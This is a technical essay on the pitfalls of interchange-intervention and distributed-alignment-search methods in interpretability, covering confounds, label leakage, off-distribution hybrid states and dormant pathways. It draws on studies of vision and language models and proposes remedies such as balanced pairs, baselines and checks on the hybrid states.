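Real sites are rarely so clear-cut. A site may carry mostly colour and a little shape, and its scores then fall between the rows.

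### How DAS can learn the confound

When the intervention site is fixed in advance, a confound that changes along with the target variable misleads the experimenter only if that site happens to encode the confound. Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes this more likely because it searches for a subspace where the intervention produces the counterfactual label. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the training loss depends only on how well the output matches that label, regardless of what the subspace represents.

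Suppose a layer encodes colour along one direction, which later layers ignore, and shape along another, which they use. In 90% of the training pairs, colour and shape change together. Swapping along the colour direction never changes the output, so it never produces the expected label, while swapping along the shape direction produces it 90% of the time. Gradient descent therefore turns the learned subspace towards shape, and the experimenter reports it as the subspace for colour.

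*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that in DAS, a low loss counts as sufficient evidence that the high-level model describes the network on the inputs in question. This inference is justified only if no other variable would have produced the same labels.

Held-out pairs reveal the mistake only if shape does not follow colour in them. The subspace for shape then scores 0% on pairs where shape stays the same and 50% on pairs where shape changes independently of colour. Testing DAS on data it was not trained on, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) does, is not enough, because if shape also follows colour in 90% of the held-out pairs, the held-out IIA is 90% again.

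### Fifty networks and coloured digits

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, tested how well observed images reveal what a network reads. Each image shows three handwritten digits side by side, in red or green ink. A digit is large if it is 5 or more, and small otherwise. The first digit is a pointer that selects the second digit if the pointer is small and the third if it is large. The network outputs whether the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is a 7 and the third digit is a 9, the answer is yes.

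A separate small convolutional network reduces each digit to a single bit, and another network computes the answer from the three bits. Each bit can carry information only about its own digit, so the site of each variable is known without a search.

In the auditor's images, large digits are always red and small digits are always green, so shape and colour are perfectly confounded. Each bit might depend on shape alone, on colour alone, or on both, in which case it could be 1 only when both indicate a large digit or whenever at least one does. With four possible rules for each of three bits, there are 64 combinations, and all of them fit the 5,000 images in the auditor's log equally well.

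The researchers then edited images by recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size, making up to two changes per image. The last column of the table gives the share of edits for which the intended model, whose bits read shape, predicted wrongly.

| How the network came about | Number | Accuracy with matching ink | What the bits read | Edits mispredicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ink that always matches size | 5 | 100.0% | Colour | 52% |
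| Trained with ink that matches 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | Mostly shape | 6% |
| Trained with ink that matches 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | Shape | 1% |
| Trained to follow a chosen rule for each bit | 20 | 99.0% | Nearly always the chosen rule | 33% |
| Built to bypass the pointer's bit | 10 | 100.0% | Shape (pointer's bit), colour (other two) | 52% |

The networks that read colour had perfect accuracy on held-out images because colour always indicated the right answer. Interchange interventions between unedited images would not have revealed this reliance on colour either. A bit for "red" has the same value as a bit for "large" on all those images, so swapping it would give the expected answer practically every time. This is the travelling confound with $r = 1$. No number of unedited images would solve the problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any description based on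 these images alone must mispredict at least 36% of the edits, on average, for some network that fits the images.

A few mismatched images in the training data made a large difference to what these networks learned, though the researchers also trained the bits to indicate size. Ordinary convolutional networks without such bits needed more mismatched images. After training on 60,000 images, their outputs differed from the shape-based rule on 50% of single edits if the ink always matched, 15% if it matched 99% of the time, and 3% if it matched 90% of the time.

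To find out which of the 64 descriptions is right, the researchers' procedure repeatedly chooses an edit for which the remaining descriptions predict different answers, then discards the descriptions that predicted wrongly. After at most six such edits, the remaining descriptions always gave the same prediction for every edit with up to two changes. This took an average of 8.6 changes to digits or inks, compared with 25.9 when edits were chosen at random. Whenever the right description was among the 64, the final predictions were correct.

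### The ten networks that bypass the tested bit

In ten of the networks, no candidate was right. The researchers trained the pointer's bit to encode the pointer's size, and it did so for 99.0% of digits in the wrong ink. But these networks compute their answer from a second encoder, which reads the pointer's colour, and flipping the bit never changes the output. A probe on the bit would still suggest that the network reads the pointer's shape, because the bit is so accurate.

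All 64 candidates predict that flipping the bit makes the network select the other digit. The procedure tests only interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, so it never tested this shared prediction. When the tests included interchange interventions with up to two changes, the procedure still returned an answer every time, but it was always wrong. Twenty additional randomly chosen interventions exposed 93% of these errors.

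An ordinary IIA would also have been misleadingly high for the unused bit. Selecting the other digit changes the answer only if one of the two is large and the other small, which is true of about half of the images. Flipping the bit in every image would therefore give an IIA of about 50%. Taking its value from a random source image would give about 75%, because half of the sources have a pointer of the same size. The results for single changes fit this, since about half of the procedure's answers were correct, and these were for the images whose other two digits had the same size.

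The single-bit design makes errors easy to count, but it also makes the networks unusual. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a network with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment, such as one from DAS, and that this would introduce the confounds DAS can learn.

### An ostrich with three legs

Label leakage is harder to avoid when the concept is itself the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses 197 pairs in which an edit changes a familiar count, such as giving a two-legged ostrich a third leg. The question is how many legs the animal has. The normal image is the base, and the intervention replaces the state of the last prompt token with the state from the run on the edited image.

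The study measures how far the swap moves Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct's scores from the familiar count towards the edited one. The average shift was 0.067 after a swap at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the output. Swapping at the output reproduces the scores for the edited image, so 0.301 is the full difference between the two images, and the swap at layer 27 already transfers 74% of it. Nearly all of the increase from layer 26 to layer 27 comes from layer 27's attention step, which added 0.160, while the step that transforms each token separately added nothing.

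Something about the extra leg therefore reaches the last token at layer 27, but these pairs can't show whether it is the number of legs or the answer "3". Images of two animals, with a question about their total number of legs, would help. If the base image has 2 + 4 legs and the source image has 3 + 5, moving the first animal's count from source to base should give 7, which differs from both the base answer (6) and the source answer (8).

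IIA would have been useless here. The model answered correctly on 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones, usually because it gave the familiar count. Even copying the whole state could have produced the edited count in at most 6 of 197 cases, or 3%. The shift in scores is more sensitive, but it measures a tendency that rarely changed the model's answer.

### The check with an unrelated image

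The study checks for confounds specific to one picture, such as the ostrich's pose or the colour of the sky, by taking the replacement state from a matched but unrelated image. For the ostrich, that image could show a different bird edited from two legs to three.

The check is a good idea and easy to copy, but it can't rule out label leakage, because the unrelated image has the same correct answer. It also can't rule out the effect of any traces left by editing, because that image was made with the same kind of editing. Using an unedited image that shows three of something would remove the traces.

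The study's text doesn't report the result of the check, and 12 pairs are too few to establish much. Even if the effect had the right direction in all 12, the true share of pairs with the right direction could be as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

### Classes defined by several features at once

So far the counterfactual label has at least been well defined. Bunnapradist, in *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a small student project at Stanford, applied DAS to ResNet-18 with three invented classes:

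| Class | Shapes | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Blicket | Purple circle, green square | Yellow |
| Dax | Purple circle, red triangle | Pink |
| Wug | Green square, red triangle | Blue |

The network learned to classify these images perfectly from 960 examples. Bunnapradist then made 60 pairs for each of three features. In each pair, the source was a copy of the base with that feature taken from another class, and the expected label was that other class. IIA was 95% for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape. Bunnapradist concluded that the network relies most on the background.

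The class definitions do not determine the expected label for a blicket on a pink background, which has the shapes and shape colours of a blicket but the background of a dax. Labelling it a dax assumes that the background alone determines the class. If the network weighted the three features equally and predicted the class that matched most of them, swapping any one feature would not change its output. All three scores would then be 0%, even though the network used all three features.

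The scores are also hard to reconcile. If the background outweighs shape and colour, changing the shape's colour should not outweigh the old background, yet it appeared to do so in 76% of pairs. One possible explanation is that DAS, which was trained to produce the other class, found directions that push the output toward that class whenever the images differ in a suitable way. Running the network on the source images would test this. If it classified far fewer than 76% of the recoloured images as expected, the intervention would be producing the expected class more often than the network does on its own. The project reports neither this comparison nor results on held-out pairs.

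Two smaller problems affect the ranking. The background fills about 97% of each image, so changing it alters far more pixels than recolouring a square does. With 60 pairs per feature, the gap between 76% and 68% is about one standard error, which is too small to rank colour above shape.

The background probably matters most, since it is the easiest cue and the network reached perfect accuracy within two rounds of training. Bunnapradist also admits that the dataset does not balance the features. But the percentages do not measure how much the network depends on each feature. The expected labels would be clear if the experimenter varied the features independently and let only one define the class.

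### Balancing the labels

The simplest remedy is to choose pairs by their labels before running the network. The counterfactual label should differ from the base image's label in half the pairs and match it in the other half. A swap at a site the network doesn't use then scores 50%, as does a swap that changes every answer in a task with two possible answers. In the pairs where the two labels differ, the source image's answer should also differ from the counterfactual label.

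This uses up many candidates. In the "and" task, the only suitable combination is a blue circle as base and a red square as source, which makes up one in sixteen random pairs, so a test with 500 of them needs about 8,000 candidates. With drawn or rendered images, this takes almost no extra work, because the experimenter can compute the labels first and create only the suitable pairs. A collection of photographs may not contain enough suitable pairs.

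Strict pairs also make a low score harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit addition with 1,024 training pairs. The researchers balanced the column and the direction of the swap, matched the preceding digit and required the answer to change in exactly one digit. On 64 held-out pairs, IIA was 1.6% (1 success) for one version of the model and 12.5% (8 successes) for another. An unused site would have scored zero, so these figures are not inflated. But the low scores could mean either that the model has no such variable or that DAS failed to find it.

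### Baselines for a learned subspace

On minimal pairs, replacing a layer's whole state shows how often the network itself produces the expected answer. A subspace that is more accurate than this is suspect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared the two in 1,103 cases where a subspace learned by DAS had a larger effect on the scores than the network's own computation. In 555 of these cases, the subspace was also significantly more accurate than the whole state. In another 317, both were right on every test pair, so the excess effect was visible only in the scores.

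The whole-state baseline requires one extra run per pair. It doesn't work when base and source differ in other concepts, because the source's own answer is then no longer the expected answer.

A null baseline shows how much DAS can achieve when there is no real concept to find. The experimenter shuffles the counterfactual labels among the training pairs, trains DAS again and tests the result the same way. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), which studies concepts in language models, adds a null baseline and cross-validation because its pairs may differ in more than the intended concept. However, shuffling removes any stable link between the swap and the label, so it reveals overfitting but not a confound present in both training and test pairs.

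Repeating DAS can be slow. In the multiple-choice experiment by Chang and colleagues, a full search over layers and subspace sizes took about 510 minutes per run, so ten shuffled repetitions would take about three and a half days. Their faster method, which picks a promising layer and then runs DAS only there, took 25 minutes, but its IIA was about two percentage points lower.

### Wrong concepts and random checks

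An experimenter can test a subspace on the wrong concept without further training, for example by swapping the background-colour subspace between images that differ only in shape. In the student project, this control would have shown whether the three subspaces were different or all pushed the output towards the other class. With ten concepts, each subspace needs nine such controls.

The control is informative only if swapping the wrong concept would change the answer. In the "and" task, for example, pairs that differ only in shape are useless if the base object is blue, because the answer is 0 for either shape.

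All of these controls require the experimenter to think of the confound beforehand. Random interventions do not, which is why they exposed the bypassed bit. Khanzadeh and colleagues give the number needed to catch a hypothesis that is wrong on a share $\rho$ of interventions, with probability $1 - \beta$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

Finding at least one failure with 95% certainty takes about 30 random swaps if the hypothesis is wrong one time in ten, and about 300 if it is wrong one time in a hundred. The swaps must be drawn from images in which the confound can vary. If the amount of ink in each digit always matches its size, even thousands of random swaps would not reveal that the hypothesis has confused the two.

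### Sources that vary in other concepts

The most thorough remedy is to vary every other concept independently of the target, both when training DAS and when testing it. If the target is colour, a subspace for shape then produces the right label only half of the time, while a subspace for colour can reach 100%, so training favours the colour subspace.

Matching pairs less carefully may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* shuffled which source went with which base in a curated set of pairs for a language model. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell from 89.94% to 89.87% when the training target came from the model's own reading of the inputs, and from 91.40% to 90.06% when the target was the correct counterfactual answer. The loss may be larger for images, since shuffling can also pair images whose objects occupy different patches.

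The larger difficulty is obtaining the images, because some combinations of concepts, such as goats indoors, may be rare or missing. Editing can supply them but has its own side effects. Researchers can also balance only the properties they have listed. The more the source image differs from the base image, the more unusual the network's mix of activations is after the swap, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to any concept.

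## How off-distribution pairs distort intervention accuracy

An interchange intervention can be off-distribution in two ways. One of the images may be unlike the training images, such as a photograph covered in noise or a composite with a visible seam. Or both images may be ordinary, but the swap creates an internal state that no image produces.

An off-distribution image is easier to detect than a hybrid state, because the experimenter can run the network on the image without any intervention and check whether the answer is right. The usual filter, which keeps only images the network answers correctly, removes many off-distribution images. It doesn't catch hybrid states, because they arise only during the swap.

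### Two numbers that move together

Suppose a layer represents colour by one number and shape by another, and that red objects in the training images are usually round and blue ones usually square. Red circles then produce states near (1, 1) and blue squares produce states near (−1, −1). If the base image shows a blue square and the source image a red circle, replacing the base's colour number with the source's gives (1, −1). Both images are common, but this state is far from both groups. The later layers rarely encountered states like it in training, so they may not handle it sensibly.

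The size of the problem depends on how strongly the two numbers correlate. Let each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the centre of the cloud, and gives more weight to directions in which natural states vary little. Its square averages 2 for natural states. In a hybrid of two randomly chosen states the numbers no longer correlate, and the average becomes

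$$\frac{2}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is 2.2 for a correlation of 0.3 but 10.5 for a correlation of 0.9.

Training on every combination of colour and shape equally often reduces the correlation between the colour and shape coordinates but may not remove it, because strong lighting, for example, could raise both. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a swap can produce a hybrid outside the natural states even within a single class. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from a source at $(r, 0)$ and the second from a base at $(0, r)$ gives the hybrid $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, or 41% beyond the edge. The only convex shape that contains all its hybrids is a box with sides parallel to the swapped coordinates.

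### How far common interventions stray

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models from the Llama family, using three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions to the current state.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the state from a small number of learned features.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

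The study's main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. According to the study, the methods can still give correct results because some departures from the natural states are harmless.

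A departure from the distribution is harmless if it has no effect on the model's output. For example, when the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to $h$ leaves the result the same. Changing a number's size is also harmless if the later layers use only its sign. But a change that doesn't affect the output can still alter individual neurons along the way, so it is not harmless if the claim is about those neurons.

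The harmful kind of departure activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, a score is computed from three units, and any positive score means class A. Natural A states score 0.25 or 0.5 through the first two units, and natural B states score 0. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one of the B states raises its score to 0.5, the same as a natural A state. But the entire score comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural state. An experimenter who checked only the output could wrongly conclude that they had found the network's own mechanism.

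Testing a swap in only one context can also miss a hidden pathway. In an extended version of the example, the altered state gives the expected answer A in some contexts and an unrelated answer C in others.

### Training DAS to stay close to natural states

To reduce the departures, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they took natural states with the concept values that the hybrid should have, and averaged them to obtain a target $h^*$. The penalty for a hybrid $\hat{h}$ is

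$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight brought the hybrids closer to natural states without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In a small synthetic classifier, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained this way on one group of classes also worked better on another group.

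The penalty requires natural examples of the hybrid combination. The language dataset contained so few that the researchers had to generate more. With images, the experimenter would need a red square to train a swap between a blue square and a red circle. Getting such an example is easy with drawn shapes but often impossible with photographs.

An average of natural states may not be a natural state either. In the three-unit example, the average of the two A states scores 0, so the network would not put it in class A. The penalty therefore reduces the distance to natural states but does not guarantee that the network uses its normal mechanism.

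### The dispute over dormant pathways

DAS searches for any direction that produces the expected output, so it may find a hidden pathway that a fixed swap would miss. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this could happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their misleading direction is the sum of a "disconnected" direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies between natural inputs. A swap along the sum takes the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.

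Their toy network receives a number $x$, stores it as $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$, and the third value seems to carry it. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the third value gives the output 5. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) instead changes the stored values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). This also gives the output 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the second value is 0 for every real input.

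Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, which the model has to continue with the other name. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

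| What the swap replaced, in layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the token's running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP looks suspicious because it has a much larger effect than the whole state that contains it, and removing its disconnected part eliminates most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test.

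An MLP can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on the MLP's output. The MLPs in a Base-size vision transformer have the same dimensions, but neither side in this dispute tested a vision model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They expect even a good direction to have a disconnected part, because natural states can vary in directions that the next step ignores. They support this with the toy network, where removing the disconnected part from the direction of the third value lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction that supposedly carries the signal.

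This calculation is flawed. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction vector from 1 to about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues use it at that length. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector brings the output back to 5 and removes the loss, although a footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the network's directions artificial, since rotating the stored values would exchange the directions' roles.

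Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the real model. GPT-2 Small gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also show that the preference measure can fall by half while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it changes few answers. Both points are reasonable, but an experimenter who reports IIA would not have accepted this MLP direction.

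In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the source's answer, which is label leakage, and is unlikely to work for other facts. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this reply and the later conference version of the original paper, in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. They still expect dormant pathways to be common.

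### Models with planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps used the normal mechanism. To solve this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds only if its input exceeds the highest value any benchmark sentence produces, so it doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers. After each successful swap, they ran the model again with the planted units turned off. If the answer changed back, the swap had worked through a planted pathway instead of the normal mechanism.

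The benchmark covers about 1.4 million interventions and two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing "is" or "are". In three of the four kinds of pathway, individual neurons leave their normal range. In the fourth, every neuron stays within its range but the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen compared two main ways to detect swaps that produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. One measures how far the hybrid state is from nearby natural states at the site of the swap. The other forces each neuron in the layers after the swap into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant of the second method first moves the activity in each of those layers towards similar natural activity.

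The table shows the results for "he" or "she". Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Distance at the site, neurons out of range | Range test, neurons out of range | Range test, unusual combination | Variant, unusual combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
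| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance at the site is worse than chance at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because they were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. A small distance is therefore no evidence that a swap worked for the right reason. The range test works well when single neurons reveal the pathway, but this is close to what it was built to detect. The unusual combinations are harder to detect, and no detector handles them reliably in every model.

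When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways. On "is" or "are", where the normal signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but 46 to 76% in the two largest models.

In GPT-2 Small, the only model tested with it, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on "he" or "she" from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes relied on planted pathways despite the penalty. DAS can therefore show some success even without access to the normal source of the right answer.

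In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity, except in Qwen2.5-7B with a restricted form of DAS, where the share reached about 30% for the choice between "is" and "are". The check that produced these figures detected 80 to 94% of the planted out-of-range cases but almost none of the unusual combinations.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Makelov and colleagues were right that a search can exploit a hidden pathway, and Wu and colleagues may be right that ordinary networks rarely contain one that is easier to use than the normal mechanism. The evidence comes from language models and one small synthetic classifier. A vision test would also have to cover many image tokens, whereas the range test covers only the last token.

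### Why distant pairs give different effects

Even without a hidden pathway, the effect of a swap depends on the rest of the network's state. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this by swapping in both directions. Let $Y(b)$ and $Y(s)$ be the network's score on the base and source images, $Y_{b \leftarrow s}$ the score on the base when the site holds its source value, and $Y_{s \leftarrow b}$ the score after the reverse swap. The interaction is

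$$I = \big[Y(b) - Y_{b \leftarrow s}\big] - \big[Y_{s \leftarrow b} - Y(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the score falls when we remove the base run's own value, and the second is how much it rises when we insert that value into the source run. If the rest of the state made no difference, the two would be equal.

The study proves an upper limit for a smooth network:

$$|I| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_R \rVert \, C$$

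Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the original and replacement values at the site, $\delta_R$ is the difference between the two runs in everything that bypasses the site, and $C$ measures how strongly the later layers curve. The limit therefore grows with the size of both differences. If the later layers are linear, there is no interaction, however large the differences are.

The experiments used only language models. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by their effect in each direction and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 when the two sentences differed in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.919 when they differed in the order of two names. It fell to 0.509 when the second sentence contained other names and no repetition. For the same kind of pair in GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15.

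These comparisons change the type of difference as well as its size. A cleaner test gradually moved the replacement value of six heads from the original to the counterfactual, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Supplying one head's value to a run that lacked the right information helped (2.575), but removing the value from a normal run did little damage (0.294). An experimenter who tried only removal would have ranked this head, one of the most important, much too low.

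A large interaction can occur when nothing is wrong. Suppose the network outputs 1 only for red circles, the base shows a red circle and the source shows a blue square. Moving blue into the base changes the output from 1 to 0, but moving red into the source leaves it at 0 because the result is a red square. The interaction is therefore 1 even if the site carries colour perfectly. IIA accounts for this because the high-level model supplies a separate counterfactual label for each direction.

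### IIA can be too low or too high

IIA is too low when a site carries the concept but the network cannot use some of the hybrids. Suppose the later layers fail on 30% of the hybrids and output one of ten answers at random for those. The IIA is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 73%, even though the site carries the concept in every image.

A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three other explanations: the replacement value may not fit its new context, other circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace spread over many neurons. The first could also explain the failed swaps in the later layers of Lepori and colleagues' models, though the attention patterns make the researchers' own account more likely.

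If the site does not carry the concept, a strange hybrid can make IIA too high. In a task with two answers where every swap should change the answer, an unused site should score 0%, but if 30% of the hybrids disrupt the network enough to reverse its answer, the site scores 30%. With more possible answers, random disruption rarely produces the right one. The risk is greater with DAS, because it can learn a direction that reliably pushes the network towards the expected answer through a hidden pathway.

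The two errors can also reverse the ranking of two layers. A layer that carries the concept but handles unfamiliar hybrids poorly may score lower than one that doesn't carry the concept but is easy to disrupt.

### Guarding against leakage increases the distance

Sources that differ from the base in many concepts expose label leakage, but they also produce more unusual hybrid states. In a minimal pair for colour, the base and the source have the same shape, so if the layer's two numbers carry only colour and shape, swapping the colour gives the source's own state, which is natural. If the source also differs in shape, the hybrid combines values that may never have occurred together.

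The two-number example shows how quickly the distance grows. Let $c$ describe how similar the base and source states are, from 0 for unrelated states to 1 for identical ones, measured as the correlation between corresponding numbers across pairs. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the hybrid is

$$\frac{2(1 - c\rho^2)}{1 - \rho^2}$$

For $\rho = 0.9$, it rises from 2 for identical states to 6.3 for $c = 0.5$ and 10.5 for unrelated states. The conflict is much milder for shapes drawn in every combination than for photographs, where goats and hillsides usually appear together.

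One compromise is to change the target and only one other concept in each pair, whereas a fully random source could change every concept at once. With six concepts, this gives five sets of pairs, each testing a different possible confound. Adding minimal pairs for the other concepts also helps. Neither design covers cases where many concepts change together, so a smaller set of fully varied pairs is still worth testing.

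Keeping every pair as close as possible would also be a mistake. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, four "induction heads" help detect a repeated name. Close pairs, made by exchanging two names, would have left all four outside the 26 highest-ranked heads. These four showed up only when the second sentence of the pair had no repeated name.

### Checking the hybrids

With drawn or rendered images, the experimenter can make the image that the hybrid is supposed to represent. For a blue square with its colour replaced by red, this is a red square in the same place. The network's state on that image is the best available reference for the hybrid, and the two should be about as far apart as the states for two renders of the same red square with different noise. Repeating the comparison a few layers later may reveal an effect that was small at the intervention site.

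For photographs, the counterfactual image usually doesn't exist, so the experimenter has to compare the hybrid with natural states in general. Using the Mahalanobis distance for this comparison requires many images. For a token with 768 numbers, the full covariance matrix can't be inverted without more than 768 independent states, and a stable estimate requires considerably more. Reducing the states to fewer dimensions first (Liu and Chen used 200) lowers the number of images needed.

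The *reward-lens* library (Nadaf, 2026), built for language models that score other models' answers, automates this check. It flags swaps with a large Mahalanobis distance, then classifies them as harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. The flags help find cases to inspect, but the classification is too crude, because a swap that works as intended should also have a large effect. The distance is better for investigating failures and discarding extreme hybrids. For successes, a range test in later layers is more informative.

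Running every pair in both directions takes one extra intervention per pair. Each direction needs its own counterfactual label and should be reported separately. If IIA is 95% when the hybrid represents a common combination and 60% when it represents a rare one, the average would hide the gap, which is the most informative part of the result.

It also helps to plot IIA against the number of other concepts that differ, or against the distance between the two original states, and to record which wrong answers occur. This works best if the base answer, the source answer and the counterfactual label are all different, as in the task of counting red objects.

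| Likely explanation | IIA for close pairs | IIA for distant pairs | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site carries the concept and the network can use the hybrids | High | High | None |
| The site carries only the final answer | High | Low | Source answer |
| The site carries the concept but the network cannot use distant hybrids | High | Low | Varies |
| Strange hybrids produce the expected answer by another route | Low | Possibly higher | Varies |

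The last row is the least reliable because interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in the planted models often produced states close to natural ones. Distant pairs may also contain smaller or partly hidden objects, which would lower IIA for a different reason. The experimenter should therefore compare the plot with the network's ordinary accuracy on the counterfactual images, when those images exist.
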